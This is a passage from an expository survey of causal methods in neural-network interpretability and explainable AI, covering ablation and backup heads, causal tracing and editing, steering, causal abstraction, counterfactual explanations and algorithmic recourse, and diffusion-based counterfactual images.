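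### Chains of dependence

Mueller also warns that when A depends on B and B depends on C, A may not depend on C. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Likewise, one neuron can strongly affect a second, and the second can strongly affect the output, while the first has almost no effect on the output because it also triggers something that cancels the second neuron's effect.

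A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output will therefore miss some of the steps by which the network builds its intermediate results. For example, Marks and colleagues found a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The circuit contained a feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing that seemed to explain what activated it. Mueller repeated the search with this feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new search found features for particular numbers in the earliest layer, which fed into features for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. It also found features for citations in one particular format, which may only reflect the texts in the sample.

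Mueller recommends keeping some of these local links and using varied texts to filter out the accidental ones. Each link should count as a claim about only two neighbouring components. A claim about a longer chain needs further evidence, for example that the first component affects the last only through the one in between.

### Components that compensate for an ablation

Suppose instead that Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. If Suzy's rock is removed, Billy's breaks the bottle. McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. They gave it prompts about facts, replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on 15 other prompts, and measured how much every other layer contributed directly to the score of the model's top answer.

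In the detailed examples, one later attention layer contributed substantially more to the score after the ablation, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later feed-forward layers that had been lowering the score now lowered it less. For most layers and prompts, the ablation reduced the score by less than the layer's direct effect, even though removing a layer can also disrupt later ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite compensation of about 70%, so a component that directly contributes 1 to a score may appear to contribute only 0.3 when it is ablated.

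The best-documented case of a network compensating for ablated components is in GPT-2 small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute heavily to producing the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scores "Mary" 2.57 points above "John", and that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Ablating the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

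Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of heads S. The score of head u is

growth(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

where the size of an effect reflects how much the model's output probabilities change. A backup has a high score, and an irrelevant head scores close to zero. So does a head that matters equally in both conditions. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1, this method scored 0.941 at picking out the eight backups from 141 heads, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disturbed.

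The method requires the experimenter to know already which heads to remove, and some heads that are not documented backups still ranked near the top. But Gong and colleagues also tested the selected heads directly by holding them at their original activations after the ablation, which sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something fails. They argue that the compensating components respond to the ablated component all the time, in proportion to its signal. To test this, they varied the signal in steps. They took pairs of true and false statements, and defined a dose λ that is 1 when a neuron has its normal activation, −1 when it has the activation from the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. The predicted contribution of a later component is

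E(λ) = own + γλ

with γ negative if the component opposes the signal. Suppose own is 0.7 and γ is −0.7. The component contributes 0 in the normal run and 0.7 once the signal is gone, so it looks like a dormant backup that has woken up. A dose of ½ separates the two accounts. The formula predicts a contribution of 0.35, while a component that switches on only when the signal is nearly gone would still contribute 0.

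In four chat models, 68 of 81 later components had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Straight lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. The sample is not representative because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The contributions also stop following a straight line beyond a dose of −1.

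Ablations can be hard to compare because their doses can differ. Consider a neuron whose activation is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Setting it to 4, the midpoint, removes its signal. Setting it to zero puts it four times as far below the midpoint as a false statement would. For a true statement the dose is −4, which reverses the original signal and makes it four times as strong. For a false statement the dose is +4, which makes the signal four times as strong without reversing it.

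The dispute is not settled. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads one by one from Pythia-410M, a larger relative of Pythia-70M. Certain other heads had been suppressing the same information, and their suppression gradually fell almost to zero, roughly as expected from a constant opposing response. But the backup heads did not compensate when the experimenters cut only the direct connections to them from the removed heads, so their response must depend on an indirect route. Gong and colleagues' method is useful under either account, because it gives a high score to a component whose contribution is 0 before an ablation and 0.7 after it, whether the change was gradual or sudden.

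### Locating a fact and editing it

Causal tracing is a form of patching that locates factual knowledge. A language model that reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations of a few neighbouring layers at a time and measures how much of the probability returns. On average, the largest effects came from fairly early layers. This result was one reason that ROME, which replaces a fact by changing one weight matrix, makes its edit in those layers.

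Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce correctly, they compared tracing and editing results at nine layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the two results had a correlation of −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

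These percentages exaggerate the failure, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also tried editing tasks closer to tracing, including one in which the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject's name. Tracing did predict success to some extent in this task, but always editing a fairly early layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

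The finding is compatible with the tracing results. Restoring an activation shows that it carries enough information to bring back the answer, but not that the nearby weights are the only or best place to change that answer. Someone who wants to edit a model should therefore compare edits at different layers directly.

### Steering and unnatural activations

Steering adds a vector cv to a model's activations h as it runs, to change the model's behaviour. The vector v sets the direction of the change and the number c sets its strength. A common choice for v is the difference between the average activations on two kinds of prompt, such as those the model refuses and those it answers. Joshi and colleagues cite one study in which steering induced refusal, and another in which steering along a direction found by an accurate probe did not reliably change behaviour. In their view, successful steering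 does not show that the experimenter has found the model's own mechanism for refusing, or that steering will also work against new jailbreaks.

A small network in Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, shows how steering can succeed by a route that the network never normally uses. It has four activations, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units:

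- Unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to the class B states should turn them into class A states.

| State | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
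|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, state 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, state 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, state 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, state 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, state 1, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, state 2, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering works in both cases, but state 1 changes class only because of unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state. An experimenter who looked only at the class would conclude that the vector carries whatever makes the network output A. Grant and colleagues also extend the network to show that such an unnatural state can give the expected answer in one context and an unexpected one in another, so testing only the first context would miss the problem.

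Changing a network's internal states often produces unnatural ones. Suppose the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal position of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical position of its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues examined three widely used techniques on real models: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping learned directions between inputs. In all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

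Some of these differences are harmless. If W is the next layer's weight matrix and Wv = 0, then adding v to h leaves that layer's output unchanged, because W(h + v) = Wh. Whether a difference is harmful also depends on the claim. The steered network above supports the claim that adding the vector produces class A in these two cases, but not that the network normally recognises class A this way.

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for cases where the experimenter learns which directions to swap. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the intended combination of properties and penalize altered activations that are far from that average. On artificial data, this reduced a measure of the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty also brought the activations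 closer together without loss of accuracy. Smaller distances make hidden routes less likely but do not rule them out, so Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how unnatural the altered activations are and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

### Testing a network against a simpler causal model

Patching single components shows where something happens, but not necessarily what the network computes. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed interchange interventions to test whether a network carries out a particular simpler procedure. Suppose a network receives four objects and should answer "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One hypothesis is that it works out two intermediate variables, L for whether the left pair matches and R for whether the right pair matches, and then answers "yes" if L and R are equal. The test goes as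 follows:

1. Choose a base input in which both pairs match, so that L and R are true and the answer is "yes".
2. Choose a source input in which the left pair does not match, so that L is false.
3. In the simple model, run the base input but set L to its value for the source input. L is now false and R is true, so the answer becomes "no".
4. In the network, run the base input but replace the activations that supposedly carry L with those from the source input. The hypothesis predicts that the answer becomes "no".

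Repeating this with many pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the network's answer agrees with the simple model's. If every intervention on the simple model has a matching intervention on the network with the same effect, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. This is a stricter test than comparing answers on ordinary inputs, because a network could answer all of those correctly without computing L.

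The value of L may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation Q of the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back:

h′ = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Qh_base + DQh_source]

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and D keeps the coordinates assigned to L and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts Q, but not the network, to make the network's answers agree with the simple model's as often as possible.

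### Several explanations that pass the same tests

High accuracy would be more convincing if only one simple model could achieve it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether this was the case in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ. XOR can be computed in many ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". These have different intermediate steps, so using them to explain the network gives conflicting accounts of what its neurons represent.

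Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85, and the neurons in each could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. They then started with two procedures for XOR and looked for places in the network where every interchange intervention succeeded. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. More data from the same tests could not show which explanation was right, because all of them already had perfect scores.

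As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had a single perfect match. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because less of the network was left unused. These networks are all tiny. The last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits, but nobody can count the circuits in a large language model.

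Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result, in which the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function, not just a rotation. With such maps, every procedure that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, provided that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough suitable neurons. This is because the map can recover the whole input from the activations, work out the procedure's intermediate step itself, and choose activations that make the later layers produce the required answer. The interchange test then succeeds however the network normally works.

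The experiments showed that such a map can be learned from data for some tasks, which a proof that the map exists does not establish. Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps on Pythia models with random parameters. These models cannot complete a sentence with the right name, but the interchange intervention accuracy on new examples was still close to 100%. With rotations, it came close to that level only in a fully trained model. The choice of map also affected conclusions about where a network represents variables. In a small network for the matching task, rotations could manipulate the variables much better in the early layers than in the third, which might suggest that the network represents them only early on. With flexible maps, the difference between the layers disappeared.

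Researchers most often narrow the choice of map by assuming that networks encode variables linearly, which restricts the map to rotations. This assumption prevents the map from doing the whole computation, but it could also cause the search to miss real mechanisms, because there is evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. The proof does not establish how flexible a map should be. Running the same search on a random network offers a partial check, as it did for probes.

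Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They think it would help to require an explanation to cover all of the network's states and to give causal evidence for leaving out any component. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the kinds of explanation, which helps when many explanations fit because the data are too weak to separate them. If the network instead contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour, the same paper calls for more targeted interventions.

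Evidence for a circuit is stronger when it comes from several tests that can fail in different ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that restoring the circuit brings the behaviour back, that ablating it destroys the behaviour, that a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and that the results hold for new inputs. It also recommends patching unrelated activations as a control. A real circuit may fail the ablation test if other components take over.

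Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same procedure without identifying it. They create many variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the task, so the variants should share its procedure. If the two networks work in the same way, their activations should be about as similar to each other as to those of their own variants. Sun and Toneva tested this on 600 networks with six known procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks with the same procedure were highly similar. Average similarity was 0.43 between different procedures that relied on sorting, and 0.01 between sorting and counting. For trained language models, the method requires knowing which components are irrelevant to the task, which has to be learned from circuit searches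 that may not have a unique answer.

For some purposes, it may not matter whether an explanation is unique. An engineer who wants to disable a behaviour can use any circuit whose removal reliably disables it on new prompts, even if removing another circuit would work as well. Uniqueness matters more for predicting how the network will behave in untested conditions, because explanations that give the same predictions for every intervention tried so far may give different ones for the next.

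## The three meanings of a counterfactual explanation

The word "counterfactual" has three meanings in research on neural networks. All three concern how one particular case could have turned out differently, but they vary in what changes and what stays fixed.

| Kind | What it describes | What stays fixed | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | The smallest change to an input that gives the network's output a chosen different value | Every input that the change leaves out | The network |
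| Structural counterfactual | What would have happened to a person if one of their features had been different | The person's background factors | The network and a structural causal model of the features |
| Internal counterfactual | The output on the same input if an activation had been different | The input and the network's parameters | The network, with access to its activations |

The nearest counterfactual also reverses the usual direction of a causal question. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) explains that causal inference starts with a change and estimates the outcome, for example by asking whether race affects an applicant's chance of a job interview. Explainable AI more often starts with the outcome and looks for a change that would produce it, such as adding Python to a rejected CV.

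### Finding the nearest counterfactual

The idea began with text. In 2014, Martens and Provost explained why a classifier had labelled a website as adult content by finding words whose removal would change the label. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, extended it to tables of numbers. For an input x and a desired output y′, they look for the input x′ that minimises

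λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises distance from the original input. The procedure raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. They suggest measuring distance by

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median distance of feature k from its own median. Changing a feature that varies a lot between people therefore costs little. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features alone, which makes the result easier to put into words.

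The refused loan applicant has an income of 4 and savings of 1, and needs a score of 3 from a network whose score equals the savings. Suppose MAD is 1 for both features. Changing the income adds to the distance without affecting the score, so income stays at 4. For savings of s, the formula becomes λ(s − 3)² + (s − 1), which is smallest at s = 3 − 1/(2λ). This value is 2.5 when λ is 1 and 2.95 when λ is 10, and it approaches 3 as λ grows, so the explanation is that the applicant needs 2 more in savings.

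The formula contains the network and a distance, but nothing about how savings depend on income. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the features as independent, and they give two reasons. First, people can use such explanations to check their records for mistakes, and a mistake in one entry need not affect the others. If a clerk typed 1 instead of 3 for the applicant's savings, correcting the entry will get the application approved without changing the income. Second, accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public.

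The answer depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, admission-test score and race. They then asked what changes would have given each student an average predicted grade. For one white student, three distance measures gave three different answers, all of which left race unchanged.

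| Distance | Grade average | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes divided by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

All three answers describe the same network, but no student can have a grade average of 8.4. With the unadjusted distance, the search tended to change the grade average because its numbers are much smaller than the test scores.

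### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. Wachter and colleagues call it a counterfactual "by a different name", because the algorithms that produce adversarial examples also search for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

A simple image classifier shows why the result may be a poor explanation. Suppose its score is 0.01 times the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and the class changes when the score rises by 1. You could change the class by turning 100 black pixels white or by raising every pixel by 0.01, which nobody would notice. The absolute changes add up to 100 either way, but the squared changes add up to 100 for the visible change and only 1 for the invisible one. A search that minimises squared changes will therefore find the invisible one.

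Both alterations correctly describe what would change the classifier's output. The invisible one doesn't help a person who wants to know which part of the picture mattered, and it may produce an image unlike any real photograph. A counterfactual explanation should therefore be plausible as well as close to the original input. For a table of loan data, limits on each feature may be enough to rule out the least plausible counterfactuals, but images and text usually require a generator.

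### Diversity and robustness

There may be many equally near counterfactuals. Suppose another lender approves applicants whose income and savings add up to at least 7. Our applicant's total is 5, so an increase of 2, divided in any way between income and savings, would lead to approval. All these counterfactuals are equally near if we measure distance by adding up absolute changes. Wachter and colleagues start their search from several random points and suggest offering people a diverse set of the answers. A diverse set helps when the nearest counterfactual involves something the person cannot change.

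A counterfactual may also stop working when the lender updates its network. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, describe a stricter requirement: the change must produce the desired output from every network in a set of plausible later versions. If the lender's threshold could end up anywhere between 2.8 and 3.2, the applicant needs savings of 3.2 rather than 3. Making a counterfactual robust to updates can therefore require a larger change than the current network does.

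In practice, "nearest" often overstates what a method finds. Artelt and colleagues note that most methods are heuristics, which find a change that works but cannot guarantee that it is the smallest.

### Advice about what to do

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a nearest counterfactual is a poor basis for recourse, because it describes the feature values a person needs to reach but not the actions that would produce them. They prefer to call it a contrastive explanation because it ignores the causal relations between features.

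Their alternative uses structural counterfactuals. If F stands for the equations that produce a person's features from the background factors, and F_A for the same equations after an action A, then the person's features after the action are

x_new = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

Here F⁻¹ recovers the background factors from the features (the abduction step). For the refused applicant, who has U = −1 in the equation S = 0.5 × I + U, approval again requires an income of 8.

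Looking at the network alone gives a misleading impression of what a higher income would do. Consider the semifactual, or "even if" statement, "Even if your income had been 10, the lender would have refused you." It is true if only the income entry in the form changes, but false if the applicant had really earned 10, because their savings would then have been 4.

The advice to raise savings by 2 does work, however. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting only on the features that a nearest counterfactual changes is guaranteed to produce that counterfactual if, and in general only if, those features have no effect on the others. This condition holds here because savings do not affect income. But the advice may still take more effort than necessary. If an extra unit of savings takes more than twice as much effort as an extra unit of income, it would be easier to look for a better-paid job,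 which the nearest counterfactual would not suggest.

In other cases the advice does not work at all. Karimi and colleagues give the example of farmers choosing where to put a rice paddy, where each 100 metres of elevation lowers the temperature by 1°C. Suppose a network adds one point to the predicted yield for every 100 metres of elevation and one for every degree of warmth. A nearest counterfactual may have the paddy higher up, but moving it there would also lower the temperature, which would cancel the gain.

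They also prove that the intervention requiring the least effort never takes more effort than a workable action taken from a nearest counterfactual. In their loan example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender requires salary plus five times the balance to be at least $225,000. If the other figure stays fixed, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 is enough, because it also increases the balance to $28,000.

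Karimi and colleagues used German credit data to see how large the difference could be. Following his nearest counterfactual would have required one 32-year-old man to wait six years. The intervention requiring the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period. Across 50 refused applicants, actions from nearest counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort for one type of predictor and 65% more for another. The theorem already ensured that they could not require less. The percentages depend on how the researchers measured effort and on causal equations they fitted to the data themselves.

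The outcome can also depend on how a person changes a feature. Suppose our applicant receives a gift of 1 and also raises their income to 6. If they keep saving as before, their savings will be 0.5 × 6 − 1 + 1 = 3. The operation do(S = 2) would misrepresent the gift, because it cuts the link between income and savings and leaves savings at 2. Karimi and colleagues therefore also allow actions that add to a feature without replacing its equation. They distinguish features that cannot change, such as race, from those that change only through other features, such as a credit score.

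All of this relies on knowing the equations. In the version of the loan example with wealthy families, a lender that fits a line to its records will find that savings rise by 0.75 per unit of income, and will tell the applicant that an income of about 6.7 is enough. But income causes only 0.5 of that rise, so at that income the applicant will have savings of about 2.3 and the lender will refuse the loan again.

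*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that recourse cannot be guaranteed without the full causal model. It also describes a method that needs only the causal graph and gives advice that works with high probability. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) studies how people's responses to advice change both their features and the outcome the network predicts. It assumes a known causal model and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work.

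Even the right equations describe what would have happened, but the applicant wants to know what will happen. Karimi and colleagues say that the two agree as long as the laws of the world stay the same. The applicant's background factors must also stay the same. If U was −1 because of a medical bill that will not recur, U may be 0 next year, in which case an income of 6 will be enough.

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) concludes that counterfactual explanations without causal modelling are mainly useful for auditing and debugging. This is a little too strict, since the savings advice works without a causal model. But knowing that it will work requires some causal knowledge, which the nearest counterfactual does not provide.

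### How much a nearest counterfactual reveals about causes

A nearest counterfactual can still help people understand what caused the network's output, though not what caused the facts in their application. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, assesses this using the philosopher James Woodward's definition, under which an input is a direct cause of the output if some intervention on it changes the output while all other inputs stay fixed. Several inputs that must change together can count as one joint cause.

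By this definition, every nearest counterfactual identifies at least one real cause, because changing the listed features does change the output. Each listed feature is also needed, because if the output still changed with one of them back at its original value, that smaller change would have been the nearest counterfactual. Heuristic methods, however, may include changes that contribute nothing.

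However, Baron finds no guarantee that the explanation includes all the causes. Suppose a lender approves anyone with savings of 3 or an income of 20. For our applicant, the nearest counterfactual raises savings by 2. It leaves out income, which would have to rise by 16, even though income is a cause by Woodward's definition. A dishonest bank could exploit this by choosing a distance measure that makes every change of race very large, so that race never appears in an explanation. A well-meaning bank would produce the same effect if it excluded protected characteristics because people cannot change them.

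In the experiment with law students, some of the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race was irrelevant to those students' predictions.

Baron recommends supplementing nearest counterfactuals with a direct search for causes, which does not favour small changes. This search would help someone contest a decision, but a complete search is rarely possible. A network with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations of inputs to test, each with many possible values.

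### Counterfactuals about activations

There is a separate dispute about internal counterfactuals. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have produced if its activations at layer 5 had been those for "The Colosseum is in". Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching gives only interventional evidence about this, because it carries out the action step but lacks the structural causal model needed for abduction and prediction.

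The opposing argument is that the network is its own structural causal model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network and a distribution of inputs as such a model, in which the activations are the variables and the network's computations are the equations linking them. In the earlier toy network, where A = x and y = 2A + x, an input of 1 gives an output of 3. Suppose we want to know what the output would have been if A had been 0. The abduction step needs no inference, because we already know that x is 1. Setting A to 0 and running the rest of the network gives y = 1, so one patched run completes all three steps.

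This argument is right for a single run of a deterministic network, because the input and the parameters determine everything and the experimenter has both. Joshi and colleagues seem to accept this elsewhere in the paper, where they allow the claim that changing an activation would have caused refusal "for this forward pass".

A counterfactual question must also specify what stays fixed. Suppose that component B backs up component A, so that B = 1 − A and y = A + B. In the actual run, A is 1, B is 0 and y is 1. If A had been 0, y would still have been 1 if B had responded, and 0 if B had stayed at 0. Both answers are exact, but they answer different questions. "If the feature had been absent" is just as ambiguous, since there are several ways to ablate a feature.

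The objection is much stronger against claims about a mechanism. If patching layer 5 changes "Paris" to "Rome", the result shows what the patch does in this run, but not that layer 5 encodes location, that the patch would have the same effect on other prompts, or that no other part of the network could have produced the answer. Those claims cover runs that nobody has tried, and several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests.

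A claim that a component is necessary can be about one prompt or about every prompt of a certain type. Joshi and colleagues class "without this component, the output would have been different" as counterfactual, and say that it needs evidence beyond ordinary patching. Ablating the component and running the network again shows whether the claim is true for one prompt, but a claim about every prompt of a certain type is a generalisation from the prompts tested.

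An average over many prompts does not determine the result for any one prompt either. If an intervention raises a model's refusal rate from 10% to 60%, a reader cannot tell from those rates alone whether the intervention would have stopped a particular harmful answer. An experimenter who kept the results for each prompt can look up the prompt that produced that answer.

### What random sampling changes

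A language model that samples its words at random does have a hidden background factor, the random draw. Suppose it answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, and changing an activation would make these 0.3 and 0.7. The actual answer was "yes". If we make the change and run the model again, it will answer "no" with probability 0.7. But part of this comes from the new random draw, because a second run without the change would answer "no" with probability 0.4.

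Ravfogel et al. and Chatzi et al. therefore hold the sampling noise fixed. With only two possible answers, their approach works as if the model drew a number u between 0 and 1 and answered "yes" when u was less than the probability of "yes". The model actually answered "yes", so u was below 0.6. With the changed activation, it would have answered "yes" only if u was below 0.3, which is half of that range, so the probability that it would have answered "no" is 0.5. If the activation were unchanged, this probability would be 0, as it should be.

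Joshi and colleagues ask whether anyone can construct tasks in which interventional and counterfactual answers provably differ. If the noise stays fixed, this is one such task, because the interventional answer is 0.7 and the counterfactual answer is 0.5. If, as Beckers argues, one draw carries no information about what another would have been, both answers are 0.7.

An experimenter who has recorded u can determine what the answer would have been, not just how likely each answer was. If u was 0.2, the answer would still have been "yes", and if u was 0.5, it would have changed. With a larger vocabulary, the result can depend on arbitrary details of the software, such as the order in which it lists the tokens. One common method lays the probabilities of all tokens end to end and picks the token on which u falls, so reordering the tokens could change the counterfactual token even though every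 probability stays the same.

### How papers word their claims

In the pilot study of 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 place each claim and the method behind it on one of the three rungs of the ladder of causation. "Predicts" counted as associational, "causally affects" as interventional and "encodes" as counterfactual.

Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% were on a higher rung than their method, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two for 23. Claims in abstracts had almost the same rate as claims elsewhere, so lack of space is probably not the explanation.

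Seven language models, including another run of Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims using the same instructions. The table gives their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Judgement | Agreement | Claims on which all seven agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Rung of the method | 0.66 | 69.9% |
| Rung of the claim | 0.56 | 34.4% |
| Whether there is a gap | 0.55 | 47.8% |
| Confidence in the classification | 0.11 | 5.9% |

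Joshi and colleagues had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement, and the judgements of claims fell short. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Opus 4.5 itself found only 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt. In a separate check, the original figure fell to 47.0% without the 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional phrases. "Roughly half" is therefore a fair summary of the original annotation, but another annotator could reasonably find a third or two-thirds.

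Joshi and colleagues are also inconsistent about the top rung. In the pilot they treat "encodes" as counterfactual, but their checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim that needs only associational evidence. They also place "the circuit" on the top rung in the pilot because the phrase suggests that there is only one. Yet in another appendix they explain that moving from a claim about one circuit to a claim about the only circuit is not a mismatch between rungs. A researcher who has patched one circuit and wants to call it "the circuit" needs to look for other circuits that produce the same behaviour, and a counterfactual about a single run would not help with that.

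## Generating realistic counterfactual images and text

A search that changes pixels directly tends to find noise, because many invisible changes can together produce a different class. Words cannot change by a small amount, so a search through text has to delete or replace whole words, and what remains may not be a sentence. Deleting "awful" from "The acting was awful" could well change a classifier's label, but we learn little about how the classifier handles reviews from its label for "The acting was". Tabular data is easier to handle, though Furman, Marszalek and colleagues point out in *DiCoFlex* (2025) that even there the smallest change can produce a case unlike any in the data.

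A generator restricts the search to realistic inputs. Geiger and colleagues used generated healthy images as baselines for Integrated Gradients, some of them from a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns such a list back into an image. Gradient descent adjusts the list for a patient's scan until the classifier classifies the decoded image as healthy with 99% confidence. The search can therefore reach only images that the decoder can produce.

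### Editing an image with a diffusion model

Most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, were the first to build counterfactuals with one. Suppose we have a photograph x of an unsmiling face and a classifier that detects smiles. Their method, DiME, works like this:

1. Add noise to the photograph, giving z = √α x + √(1 − α) ε. Here ε is random noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. DiME goes 60 steps into a process of 200, so the coarse structure of the face survives.
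2. Run the diffusion model from the current noisy image all the way to a clean one. (In the first round, the original photograph serves as the clean image.)
3. Run the classifier on the clean image and compute the gradient of a loss. The loss is low if the classifier detects a smile and the image still resembles the original.
4. Go back to the noisy image and remove one step of noise, shifting the result in the direction that lowers the loss.
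5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left. If the classifier still does not detect a smile, start again with more weight on the classifier's part of the loss.

Step 2 is necessary because the classifier learned from clean photographs. When Jeanneret and colleagues ran it directly on the noisy images, the prediction flipped for only 19.7% of faces, compared with 97.9% for the full method. But this step makes DiME slow. One explanation uses the generator 1,830 times, 60 for the guided steps and 59 + 58 + … + 1 for the clean images.

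Later methods removed most of this work. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, estimated the clean image in one step by subtracting the noise that the generator predicts. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, kept that shortcut and allowed changes only where the classifier's gradient is largest, which for smiles meant about 5% of the pixels. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, no longer remove the noise gradually at all. Their method stays at one noise level and uses a generator that predicts a clean image in a single step:

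1. Mix the photograph X with random noise N once, giving Z = 0.6X + 0.4N.
2. Compute a gradient map for the class "smile" on the current clean image, averaged over 20 noisy copies. Keep the top 5% of pixels, then only the largest connected patch among them, slightly enlarged.
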